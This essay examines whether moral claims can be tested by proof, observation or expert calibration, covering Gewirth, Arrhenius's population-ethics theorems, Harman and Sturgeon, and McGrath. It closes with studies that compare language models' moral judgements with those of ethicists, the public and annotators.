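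Critics objected to this part of Gewirth's argument long before anyone formalised it. According to *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), much of the criticism concerns the move from prudential rights, which an agent claims for her own benefit, to moral ones. The philosopher Martin Golding wrote that he couldn't grasp what a prudential right was. Gewirth replied that philosophers have recognised a prudential "ought" at least since Kant. He also argued that an agent who denies having the right contradicts herself. She would have to accept that others may take away her freedom and well-being, and therefore that she may go without them, but she already holds that she must have them.

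This reply seems to use "must" in two senses. A chess player can think that she must keep her queen to win without thinking that her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. There is no contradiction, because her "must" expresses what she needs, not what the rules require of him. Defenders of Gewirth would say that agency is different because nobody can stop being an agent. That is true, but always needing something still doesn't obviously give other people a duty to provide it. Even Beyleveld, who has defended the argument at length, acknowledges in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011) that it has met with "widespread scepticism".

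The formalisation still established that, given the definitions and the logic, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise on a short list. The test for this part of the dispute is independent and determinate, and it has a good deeper check, because other people can run the same code. But the two sides haven't agreed on the premises, so the test can't settle whether people have the rights.

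### Principles that cannot all be true

A proof can also challenge moral views without prior agreement on premises, by showing that principles people find attractive contradict each other. Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has many results of this kind. In the 1980s the philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to a claim that most people find hard to believe, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one made up of far more people whose lives are barely worth living.

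But a few plausible principles imply it. Let 0 be the welfare of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and compare three populations:

| Population | People and welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and 999,000 at 1 | 1.1 |
| Z | 1,000,000 people at 2 | 2 |

Population B seems better than population A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people in B have lives worth living. Population Z seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, more total welfare, and perfect equality. If Z is better than B and B is better than A, then Z is better than A. With larger numbers, the same argument works for any starting population, however happy its members are.

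Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, has proved a series of stronger results. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) shows that any theory that ranks populations by welfare and meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions. The theorem he favours, his sixth, appears in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). Put informally, it has five conditions:

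- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- *Non-extreme priority*: a small loss to one person is acceptable if enough other people get excellent lives instead of ones barely worth living.
- *Non-elitism*: a small loss to one of the best off is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
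- *Weak non-sadism*: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones.
- *Weak quality addition*: adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

The last condition replaces the demand to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It is easier to accept, because the alternative it rejects also contains terrible lives. Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations meets all five conditions.

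Arrhenius's proof has been checked to some extent. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem with the sixth theorem. Thomas didn't have to accept or reject the five conditions to do this, just as a mathematician can find a gap in a proof without having a view on the theorem.

The theorem doesn't show which condition to give up. Each of the five could be true or false, which makes 32 combinations, and the theorem excludes only the one in which all five are true. Philosophers have responded in several ways:

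- Dean Spears, an economist, would stop requiring a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He suggested this in reply to elliottthornley's forum post *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021), and added that a satisfactory population ethics would then be possible.
- Simon Knutsson questions the idea that some people's positive welfare can make up for other people's suffering, which several of the conditions allow.
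- Others deny an assumption about how welfare is measured, that a finite number of small steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, accepts that denying this leaves room for a theory that meets all of Arrhenius's conditions. In such a theory, no number of slightly good lives could equal an excellent one. He then argues that a similar impossibility returns, without the assumption, once a theory also has to rank risky options.

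The choice between these responses can matter outside philosophy, because climate policy affects how many people will live and how well. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) describe the worry that so much reasonable disagreement leaves governments not knowing which policies to pursue. They offer two replies meant to reduce that worry, since policymakers may not need a complete theory of population ethics to choose well.

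### Whether mathematics is in the same position

Mathematical proofs start from premises too, and mathematicians sometimes disagree about those. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. Proof checking can't settle the question unless mathematicians first accept a new axiom.

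The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane thinks the problem extends well beyond one hypothesis. In *Moral Epistemology* (2014) he argues that a mathematical proof shows only that a theorem is true if the axioms are. Philosophers could equally choose some moral claims as axioms and derive others from them. The mathematical axioms are not self-evident either. The axiom of replacement, for instance, states that if you replace each member of a set according to a definite rule, the results also form a set. It has surprising consequences about very large infinities, and mathematicians accept it largely because it lets them prove other things they find plausible. Moral philosophers do much the same when they adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

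Some mathematicians have rejected even more basic principles. Edward Nelson denied that every natural number has a successor, and Hermann Weyl rejected a principle that underlies standard calculus.

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg argues, in the Leiter Reports discussion *Rosenberg on intractable moral disagreement*, that mathematicians agree about far more than people do about ethics. He grants that mathematicians dispute the foundations of their subject, but says they agree on an enormous number of less basic results, including computations, and that it is hard to name interesting moral truths with comparable support. Another contributor points out that set theorists may lean towards or against the continuum hypothesis but don't form rival schools that treat it, or its denial, as established. Several others think the contrast is exaggerated. One teacher reports that all his students agree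 that killing people is generally wrong, though they disagree about whether this covers fetuses.

Clarke-Doane has two replies. First, the uncontroversial claims in mathematics and ethics are too weak to support much. Nobody doubts that 1 + 1 = 2 or that it is wrong to burn babies for fun, except philosophers who reject mathematical or moral truth altogether. But Nelson could accept 1 + 1 = 2 and still reject standard arithmetic. The second reply is about whose views to count. Most mathematicians have no serious view on which axioms are true, because they work on what follows from them, and those who do have a view disagree a great deal. He adds that self-interest and religion distort moral opinion more than mathematical opinion, so disagreement about axioms is harder to explain away.

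These are good replies to the view that agreement shows the axioms are true, but they are less effective against the claim that proofs settle more disputes in mathematics than in ethics. Mathematicians who disagree about the Riemann Hypothesis usually accept the same axioms, so a checked proof ends their dispute. Even someone who rejects an axiom can agree that the theorem follows from it, and for much of mathematics that is what people wanted to know. People who disagree about Gewirth's principle or the Repugnant Conclusion usually disagree about the premises as well, and they want to know whether the conclusion is true.

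Clarke-Doane himself finds another difference. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), a summary of his book, he compares disputes over axioms with the history of the parallel postulate. Euclid's geometry includes this postulate, and the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. In hyperbolic geometry, which replaces the postulate, they add up to less. As pure mathematics both geometries are fine, and nobody has to choose. Clarke-Doane is a pluralist, meaning that he thinks the same of most disputed axioms, such as the axiom of choice. (Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, makes an exception for arithmetic.)

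A government choosing between a policy that leads to population A and one that leads to population Z can't adopt both, even if each is best under some consistent theory. Clarke-Doane concludes that moral questions, or at least the practical ones behind them, need a single answer in a way that many mathematical questions don't. He doesn't think this answer comes from moral facts, because even when people know all the facts, they still have to decide what to do.

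The contrast depends on pluralism, which not everyone who argues about axioms accepts, as Clarke-Doane notes in the Leiter Reports discussion. If there is only one true universe of sets, the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and no proof from the present axioms can show which. Set theorists who disagreed about it would then have much the same problem as philosophers who disagree about Arrhenius's conditions, though the set theorists could leave the question open indefinitely.

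## Whether moral claims can be checked against observation or later events

Arrhenius's theorem shows that five attractive principles about populations can't all be true, but it doesn't show which is false. When scientific principles conflict, scientists can often look for an observation that one predicts and the other rules out. People also observe moral cases and react to them, but philosophers disagree about whether those reactions are evidence of anything except the person's own moral outlook.

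### The burning cat and the vapour trail

The best-known argument that moral claims can't be checked against observation comes from Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of his book *The Nature of Morality* (1977). Harman begins with one way people do test moral principles. His example is the principle that it is always better to choose five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead. In the first case, a doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others. It seems right to save the five, which supports the principle. In the second case, five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man who came in for routine tests could supply them all. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up. Harman thinks she surely must not, so the principle fails.

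That test compares a principle with people's feelings about imagined cases. Harman asks whether anyone can test a moral principle against the world. He accepts that people can, in a sense, see that something is wrong. Someone who turns a corner and finds children pouring gasoline on a cat and setting it alight sees that this is wrong without having to work it out. Her judgement relies on moral beliefs she already holds, but scientific observations rely on earlier beliefs too. She couldn't see that the children were burning a cat without knowing what cats and gasoline are.

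Harman argues that the difference lies in what explains the judgement. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a container in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." A good explanation of why he thought so includes the proton, because it caused the trail that he saw and had been trained to recognise. If his training and expectations would have produced the same thought without a proton there, the thought would not be evidence of one.

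In Harman's example, a passer-by sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks they are doing wrong. To explain why she thinks so, we need to mention what the children did and her moral outlook, which may come from her upbringing. Adding that the act really is wrong doesn't seem to help. A principle, such as one against causing needless suffering, may explain why the act is wrong, but not why she thinks it is. Harman concludes that her judgement is evidence about her and not about moral facts.

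Numbers don't cause anyone's observations either. But physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so Harman thinks the success of those explanations gives mathematics some indirect support. He finds no similar use for purely moral assumptions.

None of this proves that there are no moral facts. Harman points out that the average American citizen has never caused anybody to observe anything, yet there are facts about that citizen because they follow from facts about actual citizens. Moral facts might likewise consist of facts about people's interests, as a watch's goodness may consist in its keeping accurate time. But in Room 306, the healthy man's interests conflict with those of the five patients, and nobody has a precise formula for combining them.

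### Whether wrongness explains anything

Nicholas Sturgeon, another American philosopher, replied that moral facts do explain things, including, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) puts it, why people do what they do. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote his test. An assumption is irrelevant to explaining an event only if, without it being true, the event would still have occurred and our explanation would be no worse. Sturgeon argues that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination of millions of people if he had not been morally depraved, so his depravity seems relevant to explaining why he did.

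Cline (2015) applies the same reasoning to the cat in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*. If ordinary moral beliefs are roughly right, the act would have had to be a different one to not be wrong, such as pouring water on the cat to clean it. The passer-by would then not have thought it wrong, so her judgement does depend on whether the act is wrong.

Harman assumes that the physicist's theory is roughly right, because if modern particle theory were badly mistaken, there might be no proton to explain the trail. Assuming that the moral observer's beliefs are roughly right treats her the same way, though it may seem unfair. Sturgeon objects that Harman trusts the physicist's background beliefs but not the moral observer's, which only someone who already doubts morality would do.

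Harman had answered part of Sturgeon's argument in advance. He considers children who burn the cat precisely because it is wrong, and says they are moved by their belief that it is wrong, which would have the same effect if it were false. In a 1986 reply to Sturgeon, he added that someone who thinks moral properties cause nothing can accept all of Sturgeon's "if it had not been wrong" sentences. Similarly, suppose a thrown ball breaks a window just as its shadow reaches the glass. The shadow didn't break the window, but it is still true that if the shadow had not reached the window, the window would not have broken, because the ball would have gone somewhere else.

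Other critics examine the moral explanations one by one. Cline reports that Brian Leiter prefers to explain trust by perceived honesty rather than actual honesty, which would also explain why con artists succeed. Sturgeon and his allies object that this sort of argument would rule out too much. If we should drop moral properties because something more basic causes their supposed effects, we should also drop beliefs and DNA, because atoms cause theirs. Some of their explanations are also hard to deny, such as that racial oppression caused protest in apartheid South Africa. Cline accepts that one, but questions whether "oppression" includes condemnation in its meaning or only describes a way of treating people that speakers usually condemn. If it only describes, the protests are evidence of how the government treated people, and judging that treatment wrong is a further step. Cline admits that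 the theory of such words he relies on here is controversial.

Even if Sturgeon is right, his test doesn't help two people who disagree. A surgeon might think that the doctor should cut up the man in Room 306. We can assume, as Sturgeon does for the passer-by, that her moral beliefs are roughly right. If the operation had not been right, perhaps because the organs would have saved nobody, she would not have thought it right. Her judgement therefore passes the test, but so does the opposite judgement of a colleague who is horrified by the idea.

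Physicists with rival theories usually agree about what they observe. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) notes that physicists are experts even though quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, and suggests that this is because rival theories can fit the same observations. In ethics, the closest thing to an observation is a judgement about a case, but people often consult a moral expert because they disagree about the case itself.

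### Calibrating intuitions

A judgement could depend on moral facts and still be unreliable, like a thermometer that responds to heat but reads ten degrees too high. In *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998), the philosopher Robert Cummins compares philosophers' intuitions, their immediate judgements about cases, with Galileo's telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, people could reasonably suspect that the telescope had produced them. The remedy was to point it at things people could also see by other means, such as a distant tower that anyone could walk up to.

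Cummins argues that philosophers can't calibrate their intuitions. Calibration would require another way of finding the right answers, and if philosophers had one, they would not need the intuitions.

The second half of that argument seems hasty. Galileo's contemporaries could check the telescope's view of towers by other means, but they still needed the telescope for the moon. So perhaps philosophers could test a moral judge on easy cases and then trust her on hard ones. This assumes that the judge, like the telescope, works equally well on both. Martin Horky, who attended one of Galileo's demonstrations in 1610, thought that the telescope worked wonderfully on earth but misled people about the sky.

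Easy moral cases also don't distinguish between the candidates. Cholbi notes that nearly everyone knows there is something wrong with deceiving people, injuring them and breaking promises. People on both sides of the abortion debate would pass a test of such cases, so their scores would not show whom to believe about abortion.

We trust human perception even though nobody can calibrate it as a whole without using perception, but the senses can check each other. A stick that looks bent in water feels straight, and a ruler confirms that it is. Likewise, experimenters who doubted the published structure of T1029 could go back to its spectra. Someone who doubts a moral intuition can compare it with her other intuitions or with other people's. The comparison may reveal an inconsistency, but those intuitions could also share the same mistake.

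### Why neither side can claim to be more reliable

Sarah McGrath applies a similar idea to people in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, sets out her argument with one refinement, the word "separate" in the first step:

1. If someone disagrees with you, and you have no separate reason to think that she is more likely to be mistaken than you are, you don't know that you are right.
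2. On controversial moral questions, such as abortion, the death penalty or eating meat, you have no separate reason of this kind.
3. So your beliefs about those questions are not knowledge.

McGrath supports the first step with an example about a train. You think it leaves at a quarter past the hour, and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you know that she used an old timetable, you can discount her view. If as far as you know she is just as likely to be right, you don't know when the train leaves. Your reason for discounting her view has to be separate from whatever led you to yours, because otherwise you could cite your memory of the timetable and ignore everyone who disagreed.

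The second step needs more support, because people often have separate reasons. One is that almost everybody agrees with them, which is how McGrath avoids the conclusion that nobody knows there is an external world. Another is that the experts agree with them, as with evolution. Controversial moral questions have no such consensus. To use experts, people must be able to identify them, and McGrath thinks this takes an independent check on reliability that isn't itself seriously in dispute. Weather forecasters can be checked this way because anybody can see whether it rained, just as anybody in Santa Fe will be able to see Goldman's eclipse. But there is no agreed list of right answers to controversial moral questions for checking an ethicist's past judgements. McGrath therefore thinks that even if there are moral experts, we can't tell who they are.

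(Waiting doesn't produce such a list, because what later generations think about a moral question is only more moral opinion.)

### Whether the argument spreads to other subjects

The philosophers Jason Decker and Daniel Groll claim that McGrath's argument also implies that geologists don't know how old the earth is. If it does, there is something wrong with the argument. Some pastors believe that the earth is under 10,000 years old and that God planted fossils to make it look older. Because they dispute the fossil record as a check on who is right, geologists can't use it to show that they are the experts by McGrath's standard.

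Cosker-Rowland defends McGrath by adding another kind of separate reason. If two theories are otherwise equally good, the one that needs fewer kinds of things is better. The chemist Lavoisier could reject phlogiston, a substance that earlier chemists thought burning things released, because oxygen explained the same evidence. Similarly, the theory that the earth is old is better because it doesn't need a supernatural being to have planted the fossils. As far as Cosker-Rowland can tell, believers in a young earth accept this principle too. The two sides disagree about the fossils but share a standard by which the young-earth theory does worse, which is a form of prior agreement.

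This principle seems unlikely to settle most moral disputes. People who disagree about Room 306 may still agree about what kinds of things exist. A sceptic could use the principle to argue against moral facts in general, much as Harman does, but that would not help the doctor decide.

Decker and Groll's other example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, then offers a switch. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant told her readers to switch, and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say that she was wrong. Her reasoning was sound. Switching loses if the first choice was the car, which happens one time in three. The other two times, the host has to open the other door with a goat, so switching wins.

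Anyone can test vos Savant's answer to the Monty Hall problem by playing the game repeatedly, but moral philosophers have no such test. If the odds were even, as her critics claimed, switching would win about 50 games in 100, with a standard deviation of 5. It actually wins about 67 on average, more than three standard deviations higher. Schools ran about 1,000 experiments, which showed that she was right.

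Cosker-Rowland argues that vos Savant knew the answer even before the experiments. Nobody had answered her argument, and she could explain that the others were mistaken because they had overlooked the effect of the host's knowledge. But this defence was available partly because people can check the results of arguments about probability. In ethics, two people may reason equally well and still reach different conclusions. Cosker-Rowland allows that someone working on a new question in applied ethics might be in vos Savant's position until somebody answers their argument.

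### Signs of poor judgement

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, accepts that people should give weight to the views of those who are as reliable as they are, but denies that they have to treat everyone as equally reliable about morality. Treating everyone that way would require him to become confident that human cloning is wrong merely because a large majority of Americans told Gallup it was.

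In a later exchange, McGrath made a concession that helps him, agreeing that opponents of slavery had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting the moral judgement of slavery's defenders. They didn't need a list of correct moral answers to think this, because financial interests distort judgement about other things too.

Sherman suggests that one side in a moral dispute can claim an advantage when it meets three conditions:

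- Most people with an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage.
- Those who lack it would probably have to admit that it is one, if they thought about it.
- There is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

He applies this to his own support for same-sex marriage and equal treatment of women. He doesn't count the moving sermons he has heard at his church as an advantage, because his opponents would call them indoctrination. He thinks that not being dogmatic is an advantage, because people who refuse to consider that they may be wrong can't correct their mistakes. Resisting a change because it is new is a disadvantage, since nearly everyone believes that people resisted some past reform for too long. Training in recognizing common errors, such as confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly what supports one's own view, is also an advantage. He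 needs only most of the people with these advantages to agree with him, even if some of his allies lack them and some of his opponents have them.

These are sensible things to look for, but Sherman admits that he has "no hard evidence" of who has them, and that failing to notice comparable faults on his own side is weak evidence that there are none. Researchers could measure some of this, for example by testing how well people on each side spot statistical errors. A difference would be hard to interpret, though, because the education that teaches people about bias may also change their values or attract people who already hold certain values. At best, such a study would give an outsider a reason to trust one side more, just as knowing that a drug company sponsored a study affects how much people trust it.

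Sherman also describes how a later event could test an explanation of a disagreement. He wonders whether people oppose physician-assisted suicide because they are uncomfortable about their own deaths. If so, people who have to face death should be more likely to approve of assisted suicide, other things being equal, and opposition might fade where the practice becomes legal and familiar. Even if those predictions came true, they wouldn't show that assisted suicide is right, since familiarity can also make people accept things that are wrong.

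### Whether somebody must have made an error

When two thermometers in the same room give different readings, at least one of them is faulty. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the British philosopher Crispin Wright describes subjects where disagreement works in a similar way. A subject has what he calls cognitive command if we can know in advance that any disagreement in it must involve a cognitive shortcoming, such as missing information, faulty reasoning or prejudice, unless it comes from vague language or from reasonable differences in how much evidence people require. Humour probably doesn't have cognitive command, because two people can hear a joke properly and reason well but still disagree about whether it is funny.

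The requirement means something only if the shortcoming is more than the false belief itself. When one person asserts something and another denies it, on most views of truth one of them believes something false, but that doesn't show that either has handled the evidence badly.

Disagreements about past weather fit Wright's description. If two people disagree about whether it rained at a station yesterday, one of them has a bad gauge, a bad memory or the wrong day. Forecasts fit it less well. Two competent forecasters with the same data may give a 60% and a 70% chance of rain, and the weather that follows may not show that either reasoned badly. Disputes about a protein's shape fit when the protein has one stable shape. For T1029, the team found the error in the original analysis. If a protein moves between two shapes, each side may be right about one of them.

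Some moral disagreements involve a factual error. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming, falsely, that non-Greeks were mentally inferior. Many philosophers who believe in moral facts hope to explain most moral disagreement by such errors. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that these explanations often fail because the supposedly factual belief is actually a moral one. For example, the twelfth-century abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. But he was addressing Jews and evidently expected them to follow his argument, so he can't have thought that they lacked human intelligence. He was condemning them for denying that Jesus was the Son of God.

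Smyth also warns against explaining a disagreement by calling one side irrational if being rational partly means having the right moral beliefs, because that only restates the disagreement. The surgeon and her horrified colleague can agree about every medical fact in Room 306, have no personal interest in the matter and each hold consistent views. The colleague may insist that the surgeon is blind to something, and perhaps the surgeon is, but the only evidence is the judgement in dispute. Nobody has shown that every such case must contain a further error, so there is no good reason yet to think that ethics has cognitive command.

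### The death penalty

Many public disputes mix moral questions with factual ones. Smyth quotes the philosopher Katia Vavova, who observes that people might disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters crime. Evidence could in principle settle the disagreement about deterrence, which is factual.

Research has not yet settled whether the death penalty deters murder. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a report by a committee of the American National Research Council, reviewed more than three decades of studies and concluded that they do not show whether capital punishment raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. The studies did not account for the deterrent effect of alternative punishments, such as life in prison, and researchers had to guess how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. Murder rates also depend on many other things,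 and no one is going to randomly assign the death penalty to states to isolate its effect.

Researchers have made more progress on wrongful convictions. DNA tests and new witnesses sometimes show that a court convicted the wrong person. Counting these cases underestimates how many convictions are wrongful, because many prisoners have their death sentences reduced to life, and few people keep investigating their cases after that. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) allowed for this in a study of American death sentences since 1973. They estimated that if everyone sentenced to death stayed under that sentence indefinitely, at least 4.1% would eventually be exonerated.

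Smyth doubts that settling facts like these would end much of the dispute. He asks readers whether they would change sides if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence, and expects that most would not. He thinks that support comes largely from a desire for retribution and opposition from compassion, and that people cite deterrence to justify what they already believe.

He also roughly estimates how often both sides of a moral disagreement rely on intuition or on facts. If 75% of moral beliefs come from intuition and 25% from factual beliefs, both sides rely on intuition in 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of disagreements, and both rely on facts in 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The 75% is his assumption, a cautious version of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgements. The calculation also assumes that how one side formed its belief is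 unrelated to how the other did. If some topics, perhaps including the safety of a medicine, lead both sides to rely on facts, the 6% could be as high as 25%.

People could agree on the effects of the death penalty and still disagree about whether to support it. Suppose everyone agreed that every 100 executions prevent 10 murders (an invented number) and kill 4 innocent people. Someone who wants as few innocent people as possible to die would support the death penalty, because it saves 10 and kills 4. Someone who thinks a state may never kill an innocent person to save others would oppose it, for much the same reason that most people would leave the man in Room 306 alone. If new evidence showed that executions prevent no murders, the first person would change sides, but someone who supports executions because she thinks murderers deserve to die might not.

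## How AI systems are compared with ethicists when there is no ground truth

McGrath argued that nobody has an agreed list of right answers for checking an ethicist's judgements on controversial questions. Researchers checking an AI system's judgements have the same problem, so they measure something else. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Many of them use more than one method.

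| What the researchers measured | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference answer, from the public or from experts | 52 |
| Consistency across similar or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Whether the verdict is a reasonable one | 10 |
| Whether readers can tell the system from a person, or prefer it | 7 |

### Ratings by the public

The psychologist Danica Dillion and three colleagues made the best-known comparison of an AI system with an ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes their two studies. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and by other members of the public. The participants rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

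The second study compared a later model, GPT-4o, with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice higher for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu quote Dillion and her colleagues as calling GPT-4o's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct".

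An earlier experiment also used Appiah's column. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, showed his advice and GPT-4's to people recruited online, business students and a panel of experts, and found no significant difference in perceived value. According to *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that differences in style would not decide the result. Penn Today reports that the people recruited online preferred the AI advice 59.6% of the time.

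Someone who rates advice as "morally correct" is reporting that it seems correct to them. A reader who opposes assisted suicide will probably give low marks to advice in favour of it, however good the argument. In 1800 a panel of American slaveholders would probably have given low marks to anyone who advised them to free their slaves. Ratings of "trustworthy" and "thoughtful" are even weaker evidence that advice is right, because advice can get both for its careful tone.

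Some evidence suggests that tone affects ratings. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which The Decoder says could partly explain its higher ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above the human ones, but university undergraduates had written the human passages. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style.

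Advice can also persuade people without being right. In an experiment in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, researchers asked ChatGPT whether to sacrifice one life to save five. When they changed only the wording of the question, it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed such advice to 1,851 Americans and analysed the responses of the 767 who correctly identified the advice and its source. The inconsistent advice still influenced these people's judgements.

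Dillion and her colleagues warned, according to The Decoder, that all the participants were American, and that not knowing some of the advice came from an AI system may have affected their ratings. They still concluded, in a passage that Scientific American quotes, that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings support a narrower claim, that Americans slightly preferred GPT-4o's advice when they weren't told its source.

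### Asking raters about separate moral skills

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked raters more specific questions. For each moral case, a rater compared two answers and chose the better one on each of five criteria: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a clear conclusion and noting what further information would help.

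They turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Elo formula on a different scale. If answers from A and B have scores βA and βB, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

1 / (1 + e^(βB − βA))

The first experiment used 12 published cases, six language models and 590 raters. Members of the public supplied the human answers, and their score was set at 0. No model did significantly worse on any question. GPT-4o's best score was 0.33, for finding relevant features, which means a rater would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The models achieved these results even though Kilov and colleagues gave the humans an advantage by picking the best of several human answers to each case but using each model's first answer.

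For the second experiment they wrote 12 new cases, took out morally loaded words and left in irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features. The lowest score, −0.35 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, means that raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. The models may have seen the published cases in training, and those cases also made it obvious what mattered. (Newer models have since replaced all six, so these scores say little about current systems.)

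The second experiment also included professional philosophers, most of them with doctorates. Raters did not score them significantly above the public on any question. Kilov and colleagues take this to suggest that the public can reason about such cases roughly as well as philosophers. But the philosophers may have reasoned better without the raters recognizing it, which is Goldman's problem of a layperson judging experts. The experiment can't separate these explanations because its only measure of moral skill is the ratings.

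The raters also often disagreed with each other. On average, about 73% of them preferred the same answer. If eight people chose between two answers by tossing coins, the larger group would average about 64%.

### Agreement with annotators

Many studies compare a system's answers with those of human annotators rather than using ratings. If annotators disagree, researchers often use the majority answer. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) instead estimates how reliable each annotator was. It uses about 262,000 annotations from nearly 700 people, who marked whether tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts expressed concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

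Their method is a version of the Dawid–Skene model. For each text, the probability that the true answer is k is proportional to:

(how common k is) × (the chance that annotator 1 would give her answer if k were true) × (the same for annotator 2) × …

Suppose that 30% of texts express concern for fairness, and that three annotators each report it half the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. For one text, one annotator says yes and two say no. The weight for concern being present is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375, and the weight for it being absent is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0316. So there is a 54% chance that the text expresses concern for fairness, although the majority said no, because a "no" from someone who often misses it is weak evidence that it is absent.

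Measured against the estimated truth, the real annotators missed 52.7% of the moral content on average, while the three main AI systems missed 19.4%. But the AI systems had more false alarms, 16.1% against 10.1%. They ranked in the top quarter of annotators for most of the five concerns. They did less well at judging whether a text had any moral content at all. On the tweets they were close to the human median, and on the Reddit comments two of the three were at or near the bottom.

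The estimated truth still depends on the annotators. The Dawid–Skene model estimates their reliability only from the pattern of agreement among them, assuming that their errors are unrelated. If most of them share a blind spot, the model will tend to treat the few who don't as mistaken. Skorski and Landowska also included each AI system as an extra annotator when they estimated the truth it was scored against. The news extracts had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so a system that labelled all of them supplied around 43% of the labels, which makes the systems' ranks on those extracts weak evidence.

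Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review posts where the AI had found much more moral content than the humans had. The expert agreed with the AI in most cases. But because only these posts were reviewed, the check could reveal content that the humans had missed but not content that the AI had missed.

This tests reading rather than moral judgement, because a person can see that a post telling people to respect their elders appeals to authority without thinking that anyone should obey it.

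Agreement scores can also hide large differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings were highly correlated with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 situations. For example, if people rate three acts at 3, 4 and 5, and a system rates them at 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is perfect even though two of the system's ratings differ from people's by two points.

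### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. They object, among other things, to using moral dilemmas as test questions. In two well-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, you can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Most people say they would act in the first case but not the second, while a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, would act in both. Philosophers use such cases to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so marking one answer as correct means taking a side in the conflict.

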